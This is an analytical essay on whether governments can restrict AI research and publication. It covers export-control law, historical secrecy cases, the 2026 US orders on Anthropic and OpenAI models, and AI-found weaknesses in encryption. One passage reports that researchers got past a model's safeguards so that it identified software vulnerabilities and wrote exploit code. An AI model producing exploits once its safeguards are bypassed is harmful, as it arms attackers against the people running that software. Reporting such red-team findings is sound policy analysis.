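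Governments could also misuse the monitoring. The 28 mechanisms include lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' work devices, and Scher warns that bad actors could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might put perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They propose multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison depends on a forecast about superintelligence, but a repressive government could misuse a list of monitored scientists as soon as the list existed.

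It is also hard to define which research a treaty should prohibit, and Scher leaves the question open. The draft covers work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but researchers often cannot predict where their work will lead. Its technical body would answer their questions and revise the categories as the field changed. This flexibility would help inspectors, but scientists who risk prison need to know in advance what is prohibited.

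*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill in the US Congress sponsored by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. People who developed it could face up to 20 years in prison. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The British government has rejected a superintelligence ban that more than 70 members of Parliament supported (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

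Some supporters of regulation share these doubts. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) favours a federal AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but considers a permanent American ban on research into superhuman AI too broad. Marcus also thinks the bill makes too little allowance for how hard it is to measure AI's abilities and leaves authoritarians room to exploit the rules. Marcus instead recommends letting developers build more capable systems once they have shown an independent authority that they can control them. This would give developers a reason to do safety research, but the authority would still need a reliable way to decide which systems required its approval.

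### Why a ban cannot undo what is published

Even if everyone obeyed a ban, today's methods would remain available, because people all over the world have read the papers, copied the code and downloaded the weights. Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but thinks governments could recover from some other setbacks, such as a failure of chip monitoring. Laboratories could still guard what they have not published. Outsiders would then rely on the open literature, which Scher puts at perhaps several months behind the frontier. But algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect, and some states may already have stolen a few.

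A ban could therefore only slow further progress. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a 27-fold gain in efficiency that now takes three years would take 30 to 300 years. A ban would probably slow progress less than this, because one discovery as important as the transformer could provide years' worth of progress, and automated researchers could replace people who had stopped.

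Existing methods also become more powerful as chips accumulate. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in which two rivals pay to monitor each other and either could advance in secret. As compute grows, a rival that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other has less time to respond. In Gan's calibration, the rivals can sustain the agreement until about month 25 if they also do matched safety research that both can verify, and until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Gan also finds that a leader who pauses stays ahead longer than the size of the lead suggests, because a follower advances partly by copying and has less left to copy as it catches up.

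## How law and custom have decided what science stays open

Scientists in the United States may normally publish unclassified work without the government's permission, and a treaty that restricted AI research would reverse that rule. Congress has made a few exceptions to it, notably for nuclear weapons and some patents. When American officials intervened in AI in 2026, they mainly limited who could use particular models and left researchers free to write about the methods.

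### Published and fundamental research in US law

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items. BIS also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". Without exemptions, a professor might need a licence to discuss some research with a foreign student.

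Published information is exempt from the US Export Administration Regulations. *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations) covers unclassified technology and software that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting material on a public website is enough to qualify. The exemption also covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that researchers send to a journal or an open conference in the hope of publishing them, so an American can submit a paper to a foreign editor without a licence.

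There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. The encryption exception applies only to software, so a paper that describes a cipher, or a way to break one, is exempt once it is published.

Unpublished results can be exempt from export controls too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* applies to research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share. The researchers must be free to publish, so if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons, they lose the exemption until the restrictions end. A short delay to protect a patent doesn't affect the exemption. Researchers who volunteer for government review keep it if they publish in line with the outcome.

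Under these rules, a company that keeps an AI model's weights secret may need a licence to send them abroad, while a company that posts the same weights online does not. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made this difference explicit. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

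Exempting a file that anyone can download makes sense, but it also lets a developer escape the controls by giving the model to everyone, including the countries the controls are meant to keep it from.

### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from university laboratories. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

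President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires an agency to control federally funded research, the agency must classify it. The agency should decide whether to classify the research before awarding the grant. Requiring classification discourages officials from inventing looser categories, such as "sensitive" work that is unclassified but that scientists may not discuss. Deciding before the award lets scientists know the terms before they start, though agencies can review a grant again later.

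Scientists had fought hard for the policy. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, in *Physics Today*, welcomed it but cautioned that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was warier and warned of a loophole. The directive's last sentence allows any restriction that "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for, and these include export-control law.

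The policy has nonetheless lasted. Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defence, reaffirmed it in a memo calling classification "the only appropriate mechanism", according to the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns against excessive secrecy.

The directive gives little protection to the AI research that matters most today, because it covers only work that the federal government funds, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI mostly pay for their own. A president could also replace the directive without asking Congress. Company researchers depend instead on the export exemptions and the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

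### How the exemptions apply to AI

Other countries have similar exemptions because many of them follow the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has examined how these lists apply to AI. Software usually needs a licence if a list names it, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it for a listed item. Technical information needs a licence only if it is "required" for the item to reach the level of performance that the list controls.

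| Part of an AI system | Usual position | Where the rules are unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Free of controls, because they have so many uses | An unpublished algorithm tailored to one weapon |
| Training data | Free of controls if general | Data that someone has selected and labelled with a military task in mind |
| Trained models | Exempt if public, otherwise dependent on their purpose | A general-purpose model that a customer builds into a weapon |

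A model's training data can indicate its purpose. Infrared pictures of tanks, labelled by type, reveal more about the intended use than street photographs, which could train models for almost any purpose. Brockmann notes that many arms makers prepare or commission their own data, which makes their models easier to classify. A general-purpose chatbot that an army adapts for planning attacks is much harder to classify, because its developer didn't design it for a particular weapon.

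Governments also have "catch-all" powers over items that are not on any list. They can require a licence if the recipient intends to use an item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military purposes in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. But officials first have to learn about the transfer. Customs officers do not see models cross borders, so enforcement depends on audits and computer searches. Some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. Governments interpret terms such as "specially designed" differently, and Brockmann wants them to publish guidance and to agree on which military uses of AI deserve the strictest controls.

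### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's dual-use regulation exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work not primarily directed towards a practical aim. The American exemption also covers applied research. Much AI research has a practical aim, so a European researcher with unpublished results on a controlled technology may have less protection than an American one.

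In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to obtain an export licence before publishing a paper in *Science* on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, partly because the work had a practical purpose. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the main question, so European researchers still cannot be sure when publishing a paper counts as an export.

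The EU's AI Act regulates AI models but not research papers. It exempts developers of free, open-weight models from some documentation duties unless their models pose a systemic risk.

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without a licence. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale. Since 2021 China has also restricted what people may publish about software flaws. A company must report flaws in its products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available, or give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. Chinese companies have still released many of the most capable open-weight models.

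### Information that is secret from the start

American law restricts information about nuclear weapons more than any other kind of science. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, makes almost all information about designing or making these weapons secret until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. The bomb design from the Nth Country Experiment was therefore secret even though it was based on unclassified literature. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI.

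The government can also stop inventors from disclosing what they put in a patent application. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets it impose a secrecy order if disclosure would be "detrimental to national security" (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Until the government withdraws the order, the inventor receives no patent and can go to prison for revealing the invention.

These orders have become more common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* shows that the government imposed 45 new orders in fiscal year 2020 and 356 in fiscal year 2024, when 6,471 were in effect. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113, but the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, sponsored only two. The figures do not show how many orders concerned AI.

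Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support, but some apply to private inventors, including 43 of the 85 that the government imposed in 2018. The Federation of American Scientists calls orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect because they restrain private citizens from speaking. But secrecy orders have little effect on AI research papers, because they depend on someone applying for a patent, and many AI researchers publish without doing so. American courts also do not allow patents on mathematical formulas as such.

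### The physicists' silence on fission

In early 1939, soon after scientists in Germany discovered fission, Leo Szilard asked physicists in several countries to stop publishing on it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. That April the group reported that each fission released several neutrons, which suggested that a chain reaction might be possible, and physicists elsewhere went back to publishing.

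Gregory Breit's committee succeeded a year later, when France had fallen and American physicists took the danger more seriously. It also protected scientists' claims to being first by having journals record the date each withheld paper arrived. In May 1941, Glenn Seaborg and three colleagues submitted their evidence that plutonium undergoes fission, and *Physical Review* published it in 1946 with its original date of receipt.

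The arrangement held until the end of the war, by which time the government employed many of the physicists and had classified their work. It helped keep useful results from Germany but did not stop Soviet spies, and the absence of published papers alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov to the secret research.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the journalist Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that the article could be secret even if each fact in it was public, because nobody had put those facts together before.

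In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren blocked The Progressive magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Warren thought that wrongly allowing publication might help another country build the bomb, and no court could undo that. But other people also worked out the design from public sources, as Morland had. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

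No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. But the case showed that, in practice, a court that stops one magazine from publishing cannot stop everyone else who can make the same deductions.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Until the 1970s governments did most of the serious research on codes. Then academics began to publish strong methods, including public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such papers abroad might break arms-export rules. The following year George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist, received a secrecy order after applying for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after protests.

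Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a more orderly arrangement for publishing research and raised the possibility of legal limits. In 1981, a panel of academics and an NSA representative recommended voluntary review instead. Authors could send papers to the agency before publishing, and the agency could ask them to change a paper or keep it private, but they were free to refuse. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented because he thought the reviews might lead to censorship.

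The system worked quietly for some years, and the NSA objected to few papers. But it could not stop anyone who disagreed from publishing. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle at the agency's request. A copy had already gone to outside reviewers, and the programmer John Gilmore obtained it and posted it online. The system faded as cryptography grew into a large international field. It is the closest precedent for the restrictions on AI-assisted cryptography research that the NSA was weighing in December 2026.

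### Encryption exports and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only weak versions, often with keys of 40 bits (ones and zeros). An attacker can break such a cipher by trying every key:

number of 40-bit keys = 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

The 128-bit encryption that Americans could buy at home has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many possible keys as 40-bit encryption. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one 40-bit key in eight days, mostly with idle office computers, so foreign customers had good reason to buy from non-American suppliers.

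Under the same rules, the State Department let people export a textbook that printed the source code for several ciphers, but refused permission to export a floppy disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later printed its source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into computers.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle, and the US government told him to apply for an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. A district judge agreed, and so did two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel in May 1999. The full appeals court then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case.

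The appeals court never ruled on the question, because in January 2000 the Clinton administration relaxed the rules. Companies could sell most strong encryption abroad after a single review, and programmers could post source code online after notifying the government. The Bernstein case contributed to the change, but so did software companies' lost sales and online shops' need for secure payments. That April, a different appeals court held in another case that the First Amendment protects source code. It is less certain how far this protection extends to model weights, because people cannot read weights to understand an idea as they can with code.

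### Why some restrictions lasted longer

| Episode | What people tried to restrict | Who agreed | How long it held | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | New research papers | Physicists and journal editors | From 1940 until the end of the war | The war ended and the bomb was no longer secret |
| *The Progressive* | One article | Nobody, since a judge imposed the ban | Six months | Someone else published similar information |
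| Cryptography review | Papers that worried the NSA | The NSA and most of an expert panel | Through much of the 1980s | The field outgrew a voluntary system |
| Encryption exports | Strong software and source code | The government, against industry's wishes | Until 2000 in strict form | Lawsuits, foreign competition and online trade |

The physicists had the best conditions for secrecy. Few people could do the work, most of them feared the same enemy, and further progress soon required enormous factories. The later restrictions covered information that many outsiders already had or could work out, and encryption also had paying customers worldwide.

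These four cases are a small sample, and they could not include a secret that was kept perfectly. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, came close to keeping one. Its mathematician Clifford Cocks devised a form of public-key cryptography in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. But three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published essentially the same method less than four years after Cocks found it, so GCHQ could not keep the idea to itself even though it protected its own papers very well.

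Published AI research resembles cryptography research more than fission research. Thousands of people in many countries work on it, their employers profit from it, and a reader with a computer can try out many results the same day. The unpublished methods of leading AI companies are closer to fission research, because only a few organisations can afford the largest experiments.

### Restricting a model and restricting knowledge

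A government restricts access to a model by telling a company whom it may serve. If the company still holds the only copies of the weights, it can switch the model off within hours and restore it later. To restrict knowledge, a government has to stop people from telling others what they know. Courts are much more suspicious of restrictions on speech, and no one can reverse a disclosure once enough people have read it.

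Releasing weights falls somewhere between the two, because it gives people a working tool but not the knowledge of how to make one.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

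The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

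Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the department to ask for its evidence. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether officials had tested those models to the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

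Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied to foreigners from every country.

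The same essay questions whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But someone can also recover source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as a deemed export. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software. That argument seems weaker, because Anthropic had given the public access to Fable without publishing Fable itself.

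A legal technology company sued on 23 June. On 26 June the government allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for testing. The government so gained influence over later releases without defending its legal theory at length in court.

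### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices delayed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, by asking the company to limit its launch while the offices worked out how to test new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

On 26 June OpenAI gave GPT‑5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).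 Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the company released the model broadly on 9 July.

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. But refusing a request may have looked risky two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor to withdraw its best models.

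### The pause in public assessments

The third intervention affected the government's own publications. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor CAISI immediately answered Gizmodo's questions. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

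The executive order also created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. According to the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Ted Budd's office, the director of the NSA would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

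The pause was either short or partial. On 17 July CAISI published an assessment of a Chinese model (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, later listed an item on the next version, GLM-5.3. NIST notes that the government's AI Action Plan specifically directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so officials may have exempted those from the pause.

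The centre's published reports have always covered only part of its work. According to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which gives the centre's new name, still lists unclassified evaluations among the centre's duties, but these need not be made public.

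Of the three interventions, the pause came closest to restricting knowledge, but it did not stop outside researchers from testing models or publishing the results. The government can withhold its own findings without the constitutional difficulties it faced over *The Progressive*. Withholding them hurts those who cannot run such tests themselves, including smaller governments and most companies.

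The July assessment also shows how little the order against Anthropic could achieve abroad. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, while Fable and Mythos were switched off. CAISI rated the model's hacking abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let the model help users develop attacks.

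## Whether to publish dangerous discoveries made with AI

American law leaves most publication decisions to the people who make a discovery, so a scientist or company with a dangerous result must judge whether publishing it would do more harm than good. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced that decision when their models found weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government and kept the details secret.

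### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered openness in AI generally. He expected it to be mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve AI. He was less sure about the long term, because if a leading developer publishes its methods, its rivals stay close behind, and it can't slow down to make its system safe without losing the lead. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, which does less to help rivals catch up. On this view, the time gained through secrecy is valuable only if someone uses it to reduce the danger.

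Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe looked at individual results in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They first asked whether attackers would discover or steal the knowledge anyway, in which case secrecy achieves little. They also asked whether attackers have the skill and equipment to use the result. For defenders, they asked whether anyone would work on a fix, whether a good one could exist, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

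Manufacturers can usually write a patch for an ordinary software flaw and send it to users, often within days, so security researchers have good reasons to favour disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI researchers had borrowed this preference too readily. No patch can protect the public from a program that imitates human writing, for example, because people would have to change how they judge what they read. A weakness in encryption falls between these two cases. Engineers may already have a replacement, but they have to install it in an enormous number of websites, phones, bank machines and satellites.

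### GPT-2 as an early test

OpenAI tried to apply similar reasoning to GPT-2, the text generator it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model.

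Others could soon build similar models. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a model the same size as OpenAI's. He planned to publish it but decided against it after talking to OpenAI, partly to support the custom of thinking before releasing. In August the graduates Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released theirs, which they had built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's secrecy had therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months.

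OpenAI used the delay to build a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, though the company didn't consider this accurate enough to rely on alone. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some misuse, but more likely GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to a propagandist who could hire people. The encryption findings of 2026 are a much harder test than GPT-2, which was an easy first one because a wrong decision either way would have done little harm.

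### How the encryption findings became public

Most secure internet connections begin with one of two older methods. RSA depends on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses shorter keys and depends on a different problem involving points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements that use other mathematics in case someone does. Governments and companies were already slowly adopting them when AI started to find weaknesses in codes.

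An early sign came in July 2026 with an attack on a cryptographic scheme. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, but extended well-known tools and applied them more thoroughly than people had. It was demonstrated on easier settings than those proposed for real use. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, and one expert at Johns Hopkins University warned that "we might lose public key cryptography" (Roberts, 2026, *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts*).

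*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which names no sources, reports that the companies and the government had by then been talking privately for months. In its account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute, and the government asked them to pause.

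Two anonymous sources told Reuters, in the report carried by Geo News, that all three companies had done so at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The evidence about OpenAI is more direct. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported on 30 November that the company's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that The Information had reviewed an internal message in which Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI declined to comment.

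It is therefore fairly clear that OpenAI restricted this work. The evidence for the NSA's part depends on anonymous accounts. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, traces them to the New York Times, Axios and Reuters, but the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. VandeHei also says it is unclear whether every company paused.

The first official document was an NSA notice of 2 December, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). In it, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, explaining that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a separate statement with two other agencies, the NSA said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies supported the faster move the same day,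 according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The mathematician Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

The agency did not name the affected systems. Its technical guidance told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the agency does not currently approve any of those methods for national security systems, so their presence on the list did not prove that anyone had weakened them.

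*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collects outsiders' attempts to work out the rest. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's list that someone might have found a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use the word in a special sense.

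That caution matters a great deal. Cryptographers may call a method broken when someone finds any attack faster than the best one known. For P-256, the best public attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need:

- 41 million years for an attack of 2¹¹⁰ steps
- 14 days for an attack of 2⁸⁰ steps

Either discovery would count as a break and give officials a reason to replace P-256, but only the second would let a well-funded government read messages. Outsiders can't tell which kind of discovery the companies made without seeing the method.

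Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

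The next day, Reuters' anonymous sources described three rules that the NSA was considering:

1. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
2. The NSA would get a first look at significant code-breaking results.
3. AI companies would limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The sources said the NSA had shared these proposals with the companies. Reuters could not find out whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them.

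The third already exists as a company policy. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, quotes new Anthropic terms that forbid customers to use Claude to develop better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems its security depends on. The restriction covers every customer, including security professionals Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic acknowledged that its filters might also block some permitted work, such as designing new cryptography or researching number theory.

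### The lattice papers that Anthropic published

Anthropic treated another discovery very differently. On 30 November it published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest a given location. Some schemes use "structured" lattices, whose symmetries allow smaller keys but may also help attackers.

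Anthropic showed the results to the government and to outside cryptographers before publishing. The cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which found no practical break. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) says the new attack would take more computation than known attacks. The attack also requires a quantum computer with resources that *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes as "computational resources of astronomical proportions". Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while NIST remained confident in its standards.

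Publishing these papers was an easy decision by Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria. Attackers cannot use the papers yet, but defenders can, because they are still choosing key sizes and installing the new standards, and a design is much easier to correct before everyone has adopted it. Other mathematicians can also check whether Anthropic's attack works and whether someone could improve it. The undisclosed weaknesses, by contrast, affect methods that are already in use and that nobody can replace quickly.

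Even careful disclosure caused alarm. *Nature* published a story about a possible breakthrough on 26 November, and a website for the review group appeared with a list of eminent cryptographers and a promise of a statement. Knodel writes that many people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. The NSA issued its warning two days after the papers came out, and Matishak and Martin could not tell at the time whether it referred to the papers. The companies did not explain until 5 December that the two matters were unrelated, and keeping one discovery secret had made it harder for the public to understand the other.

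### The arguments for and against restrictions

The NSA responded publicly on 8 December, saying it was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and staff (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency may consider a pause in one narrow field compatible with its statement.

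The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Nobody can steal a discovery that a company hasn't made, however poor its security. A small, cleared team under the NSA's supervision would also be harder to infiltrate than a large research department. According to Grubbs, the Financial Times reported on 4 December that the NSA wanted the work confined to such teams.

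Giving the NSA a first look creates a conflict of interest, however, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. Early notice would help it protect American military systems, but could also let it exploit weaknesses in foreign systems before anyone fixed them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. Soghoian also thinks the government's process for deciding whether to reveal flaws favours secrecy, and wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government on encryption. In this case the NSA did warn the public, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

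Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the government's authority over this research. In a podcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". In June he had objected to the government choosing OpenAI's customers, but he considers encryption a special case because the state has such a strong interest in it. Two days after the podcast, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further and suggested reserving some dangerous capabilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories, Grubbs reports. OpenAI and Microsoft are both large enough to negotiate with the government about how such rules would apply to them.

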